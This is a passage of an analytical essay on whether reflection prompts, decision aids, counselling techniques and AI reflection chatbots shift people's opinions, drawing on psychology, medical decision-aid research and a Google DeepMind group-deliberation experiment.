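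One group of students received only the two studies. A second group also read an instruction to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. A third group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same study the same rating if its results had come out the other way. The instruction to be unbiased had little or no effect. The students who considered the opposite rated the two studies more evenly and did not report that their views had hardened.

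The instruction to be unbiased probably failed because the students already thought they were being fair. The other instruction gave them a way to check, and it didn't require either side to concede anything. Without it, supporters and opponents moved apart, like the users of assistant C in the earlier example, so the average opinion could have stayed the same while both sides misjudged the evidence.

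A second experiment was about the questions people ask. Someone who wants to know whether a stranger is an extravert tends to ask questions like "What would you do to liven up a party?", and almost anyone's answer will sound extraverted. Again, telling people to be unbiased helped less than giving them materials that brought the opposite possibility to mind. An assistant can make the same mistake by asking a user who leans toward the new job what excites them about it, since the answers will make the job sound exciting.

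Considering the opposite pushes each person against their own view, which is even-handed only if everyone receives the instruction. An assistant that gave it only to users who leaned toward moving would tilt the overall result, even though each conversation looked fair. The assistant may also have to decide what the opposite is. The alternative to moving could be staying or asking the new employer about remote work, and whichever one the assistant names will get more attention.

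Experiments on conspiracy theories, described in an essay on the website Brewminate, used a related technique. People gave their reasons for believing a theory and their reservations about it, either in response to a simple prompt or in conversation with a chatbot that questioned their justifications. Belief tended to weaken in both cases, but was less likely to do so among people who said it was important to them that the belief was accurate and among those generally inclined to see conspiracies. Most conspiracy theories are false, so a fall in average belief is usually an improvement, whereas a fall in the number of people who want to move city is neither better nor worse.

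### When more counterarguments backfire

Research on memory suggests that asking for ten counterarguments may not work better than asking for one. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked some people to recall six occasions on which they had been assertive and others to recall twelve. Those who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive. Twelve examples are stronger evidence than six, but they are hard to come up with, and people took the difficulty as a sign that they couldn't be very assertive.

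Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that the same thing can happen with counterarguments. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that a known outcome was bound to happen. A standard remedy is to think of ways things could have gone differently. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, learned how it ended, and listed either two or ten ways it might have ended otherwise. Those who listed ten saw the real outcome as more inevitable than those who listed two. In a second experiment, participants furrowed their brows while listing alternatives, which makes thinking feel harder, and this also increased the bias.

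Asking someone to list ten counterarguments instead of two is a form of steering. Listing ten makes them deliberate more deeply, if depth is measured by the number of arguments considered, but the feeling of effort, not the content of the arguments, then moves them back toward their original view. Difficulty can be informative, since a person who struggles to think of even one objection may have a good case. It is misleading when someone else has chosen a number that almost anyone would struggle to reach.

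Even asking for five reasons on each side can favour one side. A user who has spent weeks picturing life in the new city will easily list five reasons for going, run out after two reasons for staying, and perhaps conclude that there is little to be said for staying. Sanna and colleagues studied judgements about a distant war, so their results don't show how strong the effect would be in a personal decision. They do suggest asking for only one or two good objections.

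### Explaining how a policy works

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people think they understand everyday devices much better than they do, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated how well they understood things like zips, locks and flush toilets, wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each one works, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, but ratings of how well people knew the plot of a film or the steps of a familiar procedure fell much less or not at all.

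Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman (2013) applied the idea to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. American participants gave their positions on policies such as a flat tax, single-payer health care and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and rated how well they understood each policy. They then explained in detail how each policy would produce its effects. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower, and their positions were closer to the middle of the scale. In a second experiment, participants who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. In a third, people with strong views were less willing to donate a small bonus to a group on their side if they had explained the policy than if they had given reasons.

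It's plausible that explaining how a policy works has a different effect from giving reasons for supporting it. A person can say they support a flat tax because it's fair, or because their party does, without noticing what they don't know about it. Trying to write down who would pay more, who would pay less and what the government would do about any shortfall is likely to expose some gaps in their knowledge.

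Other researchers could not reproduce the moderation. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports two preregistered repeats of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and a test of the third experiment, with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Participants rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy but kept their positions.

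These replications are more informative than the ones with the statue because the instruction did make people notice that they knew less than they had supposed, yet it made no detectable difference to what they wanted. That is some evidence against the idea that extreme views depend on an illusion of understanding. Somebody who supports single-payer health care because they think everyone should be able to see a doctor may not care that they can't describe how the payments would work. But the replications could have missed a small effect. A simple comparison of two groups of 200 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.28. Measuring each person before and after makes a test more sensitive, though probably not enough to detect a d of 0.1.

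### Whether moderation is a direction

Suppose Fernbach and colleagues were right and explaining a policy does make people more moderate. Their measure of extremity was distance from the middle of the scale, whichever side a person was on. The instruction would then work like assistant A, drawing both sides inward and narrowing the spread. The mean stays where it was only if the two sides balance. If a fraction p of people are above the midpoint and everyone moves m points toward it, the mean changes by

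-m(2p - 1)

When the two sides are equal in size, p is 0.5 and the mean does not change. But if 80% of people start at 8 on the scale from 0 to 10, 20% start at 2, and everyone moves one point toward 5, the mean falls from 6.8 to 6.2. An instruction that treats everyone alike has then shifted the mean 0.6 points toward the minority's side. Asking people to consider the opposite would do the same if it moved everyone a step from their first view toward the opposite one.

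The shift may still be justified, like the one assistant B caused by correcting a mistake about rent. If more of the unjustified confidence was on one side, that side should move more. But on some questions the evidence strongly favours one end of the scale, and a well-informed person who moves to the centre has made a mistake. Reflection doesn't always lead toward the centre either. In a Google DeepMind experiment on preparing for group discussion, written reflection made people's views more extreme.

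The choice of what to explain can also favour one side. A user who has to describe how the move would work, from finding a flat to visiting their partner at weekends, will discover many gaps in the plan. Staying seems to need no plan, so an assistant that asks only about the move exposes the problems with moving but not with staying. It is fairer to ask what the next two years would look like in each city. Even that question favours practical consequences over promises or principles, and may seem irrelevant to a user who thinks they owe it to their partner to stay.

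### What a designer can infer

The evidence suggests that giving people a specific mental task works better than telling them to be thoughtful or fair. For instance, an assistant could ask whether the user would find an argument equally convincing if it supported the other choice. This question is close to the instruction that worked in Lord and colleagues' study, takes one sentence, and doesn't require the assistant to supply an argument of its own. That study doesn't establish whether it would work in a conversation with an assistant, because the participants were students rating evidence about the death penalty.

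Viewing *The Thinker* failed to change belief in God because it failed to change thinking, so the failed replication doesn't show that prompting reflection is safe. An assistant that does make people reflect could still affect their beliefs. Explaining policies did change how well people thought they understood them, while their positions stayed about the same, which is better grounds for expecting little change in opinion. A developer has to measure both thinking and opinion to tell these cases apart.

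The developer also has to say how large a shift the test could have missed. Equivalence tests do this formally. Suppose 100 users get an instruction, 100 don't, and the two groups' average leanings on the job question are identical. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still runs from about half a point toward staying to about half a point toward going.

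## Balanced decision aids and neutral counselling in medicine

People who are only reminded or told to reflect have to rely on what they already know, which is often too little for a medical decision. For example, a man may be offered a PSA test, a blood test that can detect prostate cancer early. He can't weigh the offer properly unless he knows that treatment for a cancer found this way may leave him impotent or incontinent. Two men who know this may still reasonably choose differently, depending on how much each fears cancer and would mind the side effects. Doctors and psychologists have therefore spent decades trying to inform and question patients without choosing for them.

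### What a decision aid contains

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website about one medical decision. It sets out the options, including doing nothing, with the benefits and harms of each, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. *Development and application of patient decision aids* describes the American Society of Clinical Oncology's aid on the PSA test. The aid explains what the results mean, what a man can do if his PSA level is high, and the benefits and risks of testing. It then has questions about his own values, which an ordinary information leaflet would leave out, and a part where he reaches an overall decision.

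In 2003 researchers set up the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration to improve these aids. Its definition, quoted in *Empowering patients in decision‐making in radiation oncology*, says that aids "do not advise people to choose one option over another". The standards also ask for roughly neutral emphasis. According to *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template*, an aid must let patients compare the good and bad features of the options and must show both in equal detail, for example with similar fonts, order and statistics. The update introduced in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (Stacey and Volk, 2021) also covers how to present probabilities, the use of patients' stories and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

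Describing each benefit and harm in equal detail can still give one side more space. PSA screening has one main possible benefit, a lower chance of dying of prostate cancer, and several possible harms. A leaflet that describes each of them in the same detail will contain more text about the harms, and trimming that text to make the two sides equal in length would mislead readers.

Information missing from a decision aid is also harder to spot than mismatched fonts. For *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, Riikonen, Guyatt and colleagues (2019) obtained 12 aids on PSA screening and checked them against ten criteria adapted from IPDAS. On average, the aids met 5.6 of the ten. Ten of the 12 covered the harms of treatment, but only two gave the chances of finding prostate cancer with and without screening.

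### Effects on knowledge and on choices

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has pooled trials of decision aids since 2003. Its latest edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, combined 209 trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than people who received usual care. They were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. They also felt clearer about their values, were less likely to leave the decision to the clinician, and regretted their decisions about as much as other patients.

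The evidence on knowledge and risk is strong. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary for the public, reports only moderate confidence in the result on values, because only 21 of the 209 trials measured it. The comparison group received "usual care", which ranged from general information to nothing, so some of the gain in knowledge reflects how little information that group had.

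The previous edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Légaré and colleagues, 2017) shows how the aids affected people's choices.

| Decision | Trials | People choosing it with an aid, compared with usual care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major elective surgery | 18 | 14% fewer | 25% fewer to no difference |
| PSA test | 10 | 12% fewer | 20% fewer to 2% fewer |
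| New diabetes medicine | 4 | 65% more | 6% more to 156% more |
| Bowel cancer screening | 10 | 12% more | 5% fewer to 31% more |
| Prenatal screening | 2 | 1% fewer | 9% fewer to 9% more |

So decision aids that recommend nothing can still shift what people choose, and the direction depends on the decision. Later reviews make the reductions in PSA screening and elective surgery look less certain. Riikonen and colleagues found 5% less PSA screening in 13 trials, with an interval from 13% less to 4% more. They pooled a different set of trials because they counted only aids that covered the risk of death and the main side effects. Cheng, Bansback and colleagues pooled 42 trials with data on treatment choice in *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (2023). They found 3% less surgery, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

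That average may combine opposite effects. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, aids increased preventive operations, such as breast removal for women at high risk of cancer, by 12%. In two trials on back surgery, aids reduced the number of operations by 30%, though the confidence interval just included no effect. The variation between types of operation could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and Cheng and colleagues rate the evidence on patients' choices as very low certainty. Still, there is no reason to expect aids to shift choices in the same direction for all surgery, since patients may overestimate the benefits of one operation and underestimate those of another.

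An aid can also move people in opposite directions within a single trial. In a trial of genetic testing for breast cancer risk, included in Stacey and colleagues' 2017 edition, women at higher risk became more interested in the test and women at average risk became less interested. Opinions also diverged among the users of assistant C in the earlier example, but here the divergence made sense because the test is more useful to women at higher risk.

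As with assistant B in the same example, uptake figures alone don't show whether an aid steered anyone. Accurate figures would reduce demand for surgery among patients who had expected too much from it, but so would a leaflet that exaggerated the complications. Some developers build aids to promote a particular choice, such as the bowel screening aid described in *Effectiveness of a decision aid for promoting colorectal cancer screening in Spain*. At the larger of two health centres, that aid raised knowledge and may have raised intentions to have a test.

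### Whether a choice fits the patient's values

Researchers judge an aid mainly by whether patients' choices fit what they care about once they know the facts. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide how many men should have a PSA test. In the 2017 edition, Stacey and colleagues describe a trial in which men who declined the test after using an aid were less worried about prostate cancer than aid users who asked for it. Under usual care, men who declined were about as worried as men who asked for the test. The aid seems to have helped men act on their own concerns.

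Researchers often measure informed choice with the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which *Operationalising and Measuring Informed Choice in Healthcare* discusses in a survey of 16 earlier reviews. For a screening test, researchers record whether patients know enough about it, whether they favour it, and whether they take it. A choice counts as informed if the patient knows enough about the test and their decision matches their attitude to it.

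The combined score can rise even if the fit between values and choices stays the same. Say that 30% of patients pass the knowledge test under usual care and 60% pass it with an aid, and that in both groups 80% of patients act in line with their attitude, whether or not they pass. The share making an informed choice is then

- usual care: 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%
- decision aid: 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%

The score doubles even though the aid only taught people facts. Something like this may have happened in the real trials. In the 2017 edition, aids roughly doubled the share of informed choices in the eight trials that used this measure (a ratio of 2.08). In the six trials that measured how well choices fit values without counting knowledge, there was no difference between the groups. The evidence that aids inform people is therefore much better than the evidence that they help people act on their values.

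The measure also turns knowledge and attitude into yes-or-no scores, and researchers disagree about where to put the cut-off. It doesn't record whether patients deliberated, so someone who learned the facts and then chose on impulse would count as having made an informed choice if their attitude happened to match that choice. *Operationalising and Measuring Informed Choice in Healthcare* reports that no two of the 16 reviews defined the same concept identically.

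The most serious steering problem is that a decision aid can change people's attitudes as well as their choices. *Supporting Informed Decision Making for Prostate Specific Antigen (PSA) Testing* reports a trial of Prosdex, a web-based aid. Men who used it learned more, thought less favourably of the test and were less inclined to have it. The researchers treated the agreement between attitude and intention, among men who knew more, as informed decision making. They may well be right, but a slanted website that taught the same facts and dwelt on the harms could produce the same agreement. Asking men beforehand how much they fear cancer or incontinence would give a firmer baseline, though an imperfect one. An aid is supposed to help people discover what they value, so some genuine changes in values would look like inconsistency.

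The Prosdex trial also had two control groups that did not receive the aid, only one of which received a questionnaire. Men in that group went on to have more PSA tests than men in the other. Apparently, just asking men about a test can make them more likely to have it.

### How motivational interviewing draws out arguments for change

Some counsellors deliberately use questions to change behaviour. The psychologist William Miller introduced motivational interviewing in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick, at first mainly for people with drinking problems. Many such people are ambivalent, with reasons both to cut down and to carry on. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide, describes resistance to change as an expression of this ambivalence rather than a character trait. An ambivalent client will probably respond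 to a lecture by arguing for drinking, so motivational interviewing aims to have the client argue for change instead.

Motivational interviewing has four stages. The counsellor first builds trust by listening, then agrees with the client on a goal, such as drinking less. In the third stage, called evoking, the counsellor asks open questions that are likely to draw out reasons for change, such as "What worries you about your drinking?" or "What would be better if you cut down?" When the client gives such a reason, which counsellors call change talk, the counsellor asks for an example, repeats the thought in slightly different words or expresses approval. When the client defends drinking, the counsellor acknowledges the point respectfully but doesn't ask for more. From time to time, the counsellor summarises the client's reasons for change. In the fourth stage, once the client sounds ready,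 they plan what to do together.

The method works partly because people tend to come to believe what they hear themselves argue. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, explains that this is likely when the issue matters to them and they don't feel pressured. The client supplies every argument, and all of them may be true, but the counsellor determines which ones the client develops and hears again. The client's view therefore shifts for reasons other than the overall balance of the arguments. This is steering by the definition used here, even when it is plainly good for the client.

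An invented exchange about the job offer shows how easily this can happen. An assistant asks how the user feels about moving, and the user answers, "I'd finally run my own team, but my partner has only just settled here." The assistant could ask, "What would you do with your own team?", and the user would describe projects they have wanted to try for years. Or it could ask, "What has settling here been like for your partner?", and the user would mention new friends and a choir. Both questions are open, take up something the user said, and recommend nothing. But if each follow-up brings out two more reasons on the same side, a user who began with one reason each way would have seven for going and one for staying after three questions about the team. Even an accurate summary would then make the move look like the obvious choice. A chatbot modelled on non-directive questioning has to choose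 what to follow up after almost every answer.

The person asking questions may not notice the pattern in their own choices. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller recalls that people watching him demonstrate his counselling kept interrupting to ask why he had chosen to reflect one thing the client said rather than another. Their questions made him aware of rules he had been following unconsciously.

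To find out whether the selective questions matter, researchers have to separate them from the sympathetic listening that accompanies them. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rose call these the method's technical and relational components. A New Zealand trial came close to separating them. Some patients with alcohol dependence received motivational interviewing on top of their usual treatment. Others received counselling that used much the same listening skills but did not try to influence the direction of change. Six months later, heavy drinking was significantly less common after motivational interviewing, while patients who received only the listening did no better than those on usual treatment alone.

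### What happens when counsellors explore both sides

Decisional balance is the even-handed alternative, in which a counsellor explores the gains and losses of each option equally and tries not to influence the result. Benjamin Franklin described a version of it in 1772 to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on a hard decision. Franklin listed reasons for and against in two columns over three or four days. He then crossed out reasons that balanced each other, such as one reason for that seemed as weighty as two against, until he could see which side had something left. In the 1970s the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann turned the idea into a counselling procedure.

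A counsellor who wants to stay neutral has to balance the whole conversation, as well as the list of pros and cons. Miller advises giving balanced attention to both sides when listening, asking questions, requesting more detail, affirming, reflecting and summarising, because an imbalance in any of these can sway the client without the client noticing.

In 2015 Miller and Rose reviewed the studies up to 2012 that had measured how decisional balance affects behaviour, and concluded that it can weaken commitment to change in people who are still ambivalent. The most direct evidence comes from four experiments by Nenkov and Gollwitzer, who asked people to consider the good and bad consequences of pursuing a real goal of their own. This made people less committed to the goal if they had not yet decided whether to pursue it, but more committed if they had, perhaps because they responded to the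 drawbacks by rehearsing their reasons for pursuing it.

Studies of drinking suggest the same, though less clearly. In a trial with 509 heavy drinkers at American colleges, motivational interviewing reduced drinking compared with a control group, but motivational interviewing plus a decisional balance exercise did not. The researchers thought the exercise had reminded students of what they gained from drinking. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* reports this difference at the one-month follow-up. It also describes a trial with 131 students in which decisional balance on its own, in person or on paper, made no difference to drinking after two weeks or six months. In another study, drinking fell after a decisional balance exercise, but the interviewer followed the exercise by exploring only the reasons for drinking less.

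The same problem may arise with medical screening. *Motivational Interviewing to Improve the Uptake of Colorectal Cancer Screening* suggests that exploring ambivalence may have made people more reluctant to be screened in two studies that placed more weight on it.

Miller and Rose's conclusion is plausible, though Miller invented the rival method and the studies are few and varied. Two pooled analyses of alcohol programmes for students differ on whether adding decisional balance helps. Miller and Rose reject the one that found a benefit, because it misclassified two of its 12 studies and nine others could not isolate the effect of decisional balance.

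If the conclusion is right, balanced questions can shift opinion in one direction. A user who half wants to move for the job may become less keen after an assistant asks equally about the pros and cons. Someone who doesn't commit to moving stays by default, so the exercise favours staying. This isn't necessarily steering, since the user may have been overlooking real drawbacks. But developers can't assume that balanced questions will leave the average opinion unchanged. The effect may also be hard to detect, because the same questions may make undecided users less committed and decided users more committed, and these changes would partly cancel out in a mixed group.

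Miller and Rose still recommend decisional balance when a counsellor means to stay neutral, for example with someone considering whether to have children or donate an organ. They advise against it when the goal is change. Whether to stay neutral is an ethical question that the technique can't settle. For this, Miller borrows a test from his colleague Terri Moyers, who imagines a waitress on her feet ten hours a day whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary. The test is whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion. She probably would if the client were thinking about having children, but not if the client were a drunk driver.

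### Whether genetic counsellors manage to be non-directive

Genetic counsellors have made neutrality a professional principle. They advise people on matters such as whether to be tested for an inherited disease or what to do after a prenatal diagnosis. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* quotes a standard description of non-directive counselling, which helps patients reach their own decisions without guiding them toward an outcome that the counsellor or the genetics service has chosen in advance. American counsellors adopted the principle in the late 1960s, partly to distance themselves from eugenics, and Switzerland has written it into law. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* identifies two elements of non-directiveness: full, unbiased information and an empathic relationship that helps people work toward their own decision.

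Counsellors' own accounts suggest that they are often not neutral. *‘It’s a nightmare’* reports interviews with German and Swiss experts about genome sequencing for children. Parents frequently asked them, "What would you do?" Some experts said they never answered. Others answered when parents seemed helpless or short of time, or told them what other parents had chosen. Telling parents what others chose in effect recommends the majority's choice, even though it sounds neutral.

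In *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, a participant in the training programme acknowledged that counsellors sometimes give "obviously directive suggestions" about Down syndrome because families with disabled children get too little social support. The participant's example was the question "Why would you like to rear such a child", which clearly implies a recommendation. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* reports that British midwives and obstetricians also describe slipping into directive counselling, partly because patients ask for it.

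In interviews, these professionals could report only the steering they had noticed, and even an expert can steer without noticing. Carl Rogers, the psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, believed he accepted whatever his clients said without favouring any of it. In 1966 Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's sessions and found that Rogers responded more encouragingly to certain kinds of statement. According to Miller, Rogers denied doing so.

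Researchers can also use transcripts to measure the pattern. Miller and Rose recommend calculating separately how likely a counsellor is to respond in a given way after the client speaks for change and after the client speaks against it. Suppose a patient makes 40 remarks in favour of a genetic test and 20 against. A counsellor who follows up 30 of the 40 and 5 of the 20 has follow-up rates of 75% and 25%, which is a clear tilt.

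What counts as an even score is less obvious. If the counsellor follows up half the remarks on each side, 20 for the test and 10 against, the conversation reinforces the patient's existing lean. Fifteen follow-ups each way would satisfy decisional balance, but they would cover 75% of the remarks against the test and only 37.5% of those in favour, which pushes against the lean. Anyone who scores an assistant's transcripts for neutrality has to choose between these two standards or report both.

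## Google DeepMind's reflection chatbot before group discussion

A chatbot that asks questions has to choose what to follow up, which is easier when the system already has the answer. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some saw explanations from an AI system that was always right, and others saw the relevant information turned into a question. The questions helped people spot flawed statements better than the explanations did. Such questions lead people toward the system's answer, which is easier to justify when an argument is invalid than when someone is deciding where to live.

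Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023), in *Thinking Assistants*, asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years, a question with no right answer. One group wrote a diary entry, and the others talked to a chatbot that asked questions, gave advice, or did both. Two raters counted the reasons and strategies in each text without knowing which group it came from. People whose chatbot did both gave significantly more reasons and strategies than any other group, but they didn't rate their own thinking as deeper.

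That group also used more words about leisure than the other three. In one reply, the chatbot set one attraction of a career, professional milestones, against three on the other side, personal time, health and relationships. Park and colleagues measured how much people reasoned, not which priority they chose, so the study can't show whether this emphasis affected their choice.

In *Help Me Reflect* (Yeo, Lim and colleagues, 2024), 120 people wrote a comment on whether violent video games make young people violent. Some could first read short descriptions of imaginary people with different views, and 70% of this group covered both sides in their comments, compared with 24% of the control group, which had no help. Others first answered questions about their own past. They covered more themes than the control group (3.8 on average instead of 2.6), but only 30% of them covered both sides, so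 whether they deliberated more deeply depends on the measure.

A question can also contain a recommendation. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for doctors who treat chronic back pain. One of its questions is whether a patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", with a note that this would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%. Six spine specialists thought the questions would be of limited help, largely because they already considered the important factors.

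### A chatbot told to ask neutral questions

*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a developer simply tells a chatbot to be neutral. The study recruited 128 people facing a big decision, such as whether to quit a job or move to a new city. Participants wrote down their thoughts and then discussed them with one of two chatbots. The researchers instructed the simpler one to ask one short, "neutral, non-leading" question at a time and not to introduce new viewpoints.

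The other chatbot had the same goals but kept track of what each user had talked about. It sorted their thoughts into three categories: feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It gave each category one point per thought and one per supporting detail. A user who had mentioned rent, salary and commuting, with four supporting details, would have 7 points for outside circumstances. If they had said nothing about past experience, the chatbot might ask about an earlier move.

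Users of the simpler chatbot wrote more analytically than users of the other one (d = 0.51), with more words about causes, insights and uncertainty, and used fewer emotional words (d = 0.35). Tarvirdians and colleagues conclude that the simpler chatbot pushed everyone toward the same analytical style. They also cite the finding that people who began by writing emotionally became much less emotional, but this happened with the other chatbot too (d = -1.14 in both cases). People selected for an unusually emotional first text will tend to write a more ordinary second one, whichever chatbot they use. The comparison between the two chatbots is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them.

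Asking mainly analytical questions can favour one option even if no single question does. If a user's main reason for moving is the salary and their main reason for staying is attachment to friends, analytical questions will probably strengthen the case for moving. Tarvirdians and colleagues didn't ask people to reach a decision, so the effect on choices is unknown. Balancing the kinds of question wouldn't guarantee fairness between options either, because different kinds of consideration, such as high rent and loneliness, can both count against moving.

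### The chatbot, the written exercise and the video

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, did measure opinions, in a Google DeepMind experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a short factual introduction to one of three policies:

- ending federal funding for public broadcasters such as NPR and PBS
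- requiring many people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to work, study or do community service
- allowing local police to use live facial recognition in public

Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes talking to the chatbot, writing down their reflections or watching an irrelevant video. They rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes with two other people from the same condition, and gave a final rating.

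People in the writing condition answered three questions: what their view was and the main consideration behind it; what they knew, didn't know and assumed; and how someone with a different view might reason. The chatbot aimed to draw out the same three things, but could adapt to what the user said. It was instructed not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's position, or try to make the user less extreme. It could ask how the policy would work in practice, and it spent the last two minutes helping the user sum up.

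This chatbot had more freedom than the simpler one in the Reflecti-Mate study. It knew the user's starting rating and could introduce one competing consideration itself. When one participant opposed facial recognition on privacy grounds, the chatbot raised the argument that police could use it to quickly pick out suspects in a crowd. When a supporter of a Medicaid work requirement said health was important, the chatbot asked how the requirement fit with the fact that people may need to be healthy to work. The first participant's rating stayed at 1. The second's was still 5 after the chat but fell to 4 after the group discussion. Both replies resemble the instruction to consider the opposite, and they are even-handed only if supporters and opponents hear equally strong objections.

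The chatbot had no access to the web. If a user asked for a fact, it could suggest a search, and so influence which facts the user found. Of the 53 people who received such a suggestion, 22 said they had looked something up. Those 22 changed their ratings by an unusually large 0.76 points on average, but the group is too small to show whether searching caused the change.

### How the Discourse Quality Index works

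Li and colleagues' main measure was the quality of the group discussion. They used the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 to assess political debate. The index draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should argue with one another. Li and colleagues replaced its measure of participation in parliament with one of engagement in a chat, and scored each relevant message on seven scales.

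| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it or builds on it |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups the policy affects | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
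| Respect for others' proposals | 0: only negative remarks | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructiveness | 0: sticks to a position | 2: seeks common ground on the policy itself |

Under these rules, the message "I'm against it" scores 3, because three of the scales give 1 point for a neutral remark. Adding one complete reason raises the score to 5, and also mentioning an opposing argument without praising or attacking it raises it to 7. A group's score is the average across its relevant messages.

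The index rewards compromise, which is itself a position, although it doesn't measure which side a discussion favours. It also measures what people say to others, not how deeply they deliberate. A person could think hard, remain firmly opposed and say so in one blunt sentence.

*From DQI to C-DQI* (2026), which adapts the index for automatic scoring, lists four requirements from the 2003 work: a measure should have a basis in theory, rely on observable behaviour, apply in different settings and give reliable scores. To check reliability, Li and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4, score every message three times. Its group scores correlated at 0.88 with those from a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters also scored 108 messages. On the 89 that both the raters and Gemma considered relevant, total scores correlated at 0.70 and were within one point of each other 48% of the time. For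 respect toward affected groups, the correlation was only 0.05, partly because most messages got the same score.

Gemma 4 both scored the messages and ran the reflection chatbot, which may have biased the scores in favour of one condition. If the chatbot taught users to write in a way that Gemma 4 rates highly, scores could rise without a matching improvement in discussion. Averaging largely cancels out random scoring errors, but it would not remove this bias. Agreement with Gemini makes the bias less likely, although Google developed both models. Human scores for many more messages from each condition would be a better check.

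### Whether the discussions improved

Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than groups that had watched the video (d = 0.31) and 0.19 points higher than groups that had written their reflections (d = 0.27). Both differences remained significant after correction for three comparisons. The 0.23-point difference is about what would result if one message in nine mentioned an opposing argument instead of ignoring it. Written reflection on its own made almost no difference (d = 0.05).

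The chatbot's advantage over the video is more secure than its advantage over written reflection, which was no longer quite significant (p = 0.054) when Li and colleagues gave equal weight to each group member instead of each message. The results for the separate scales don't show much about how discussions improved. Only one of 21 comparisons had a p value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one.

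Li and colleagues tried to put a supporter and an opponent in every group, but the people they recruited leaned too heavily one way on public broadcasting and facial recognition, so 88 groups had members on only one side. Compared with the video, the chatbot raised discussion quality by 0.27 points in the 303 mixed groups (d = 0.38) and by 0.03 points in the one-sided groups. The published confidence intervals imply that the difference between these gains could be anywhere from about -0.1 to 0.6 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that one-sided groups benefit less. It would make sense if they did, since practice in understanding opponents should help most when there is an opponent to talk to.

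Before the discussion, chatbot users reported slightly more empathy for people on the other side (d = 0.15) and a slightly better understanding of their reasons (d = 0.17) than people who had written their reflections. However, 41.7% of people who did the written exercise admitted that they lacked some relevant knowledge, compared with 21.5% of chatbot users, probably because the exercise asked everyone about gaps in their knowledge and the chatbot asked only some users. People who wrote also rated their understanding of the policy lower than video watchers did, which is consistent with the illusion of explanatory depth.

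Written reflection left people with more extreme views than the video did (d = 0.14). The increase was 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 is the midpoint of the original rating scale and 3 is either end. Li and colleagues relate this to the theory that people who reason alone mostly find arguments for what they already think. The evidence is weak, because the p value was 0.041 and this was one of 18 such comparisons. Chatbot users fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot avoids the problem. After the group discussion, views were about equally extreme in all three conditions.

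### Whether the chat moved opinion in one direction

The chatbot changed more opinions before the discussion than writing or the video did, but by the end the amount of change was similar in all three conditions.

| | Chatbot | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
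| Average movement before the discussion | 0.42 points | 0.30 points | 0.24 points |
| Average movement from start to finish | 0.73 points | 0.76 points | 0.79 points |

The video was unrelated to the policies, so the 0.24 points in its column mostly reflect the normal variation when people answer the same question twice. The paper's text also gives effect sizes for the extra movement with the chatbot before the discussion, but the two appear to be swapped. It gives d = 0.25 for the smaller gap, with written reflection, and d = 0.18 for the larger gap, with the video. Swapping them back makes both consistent with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

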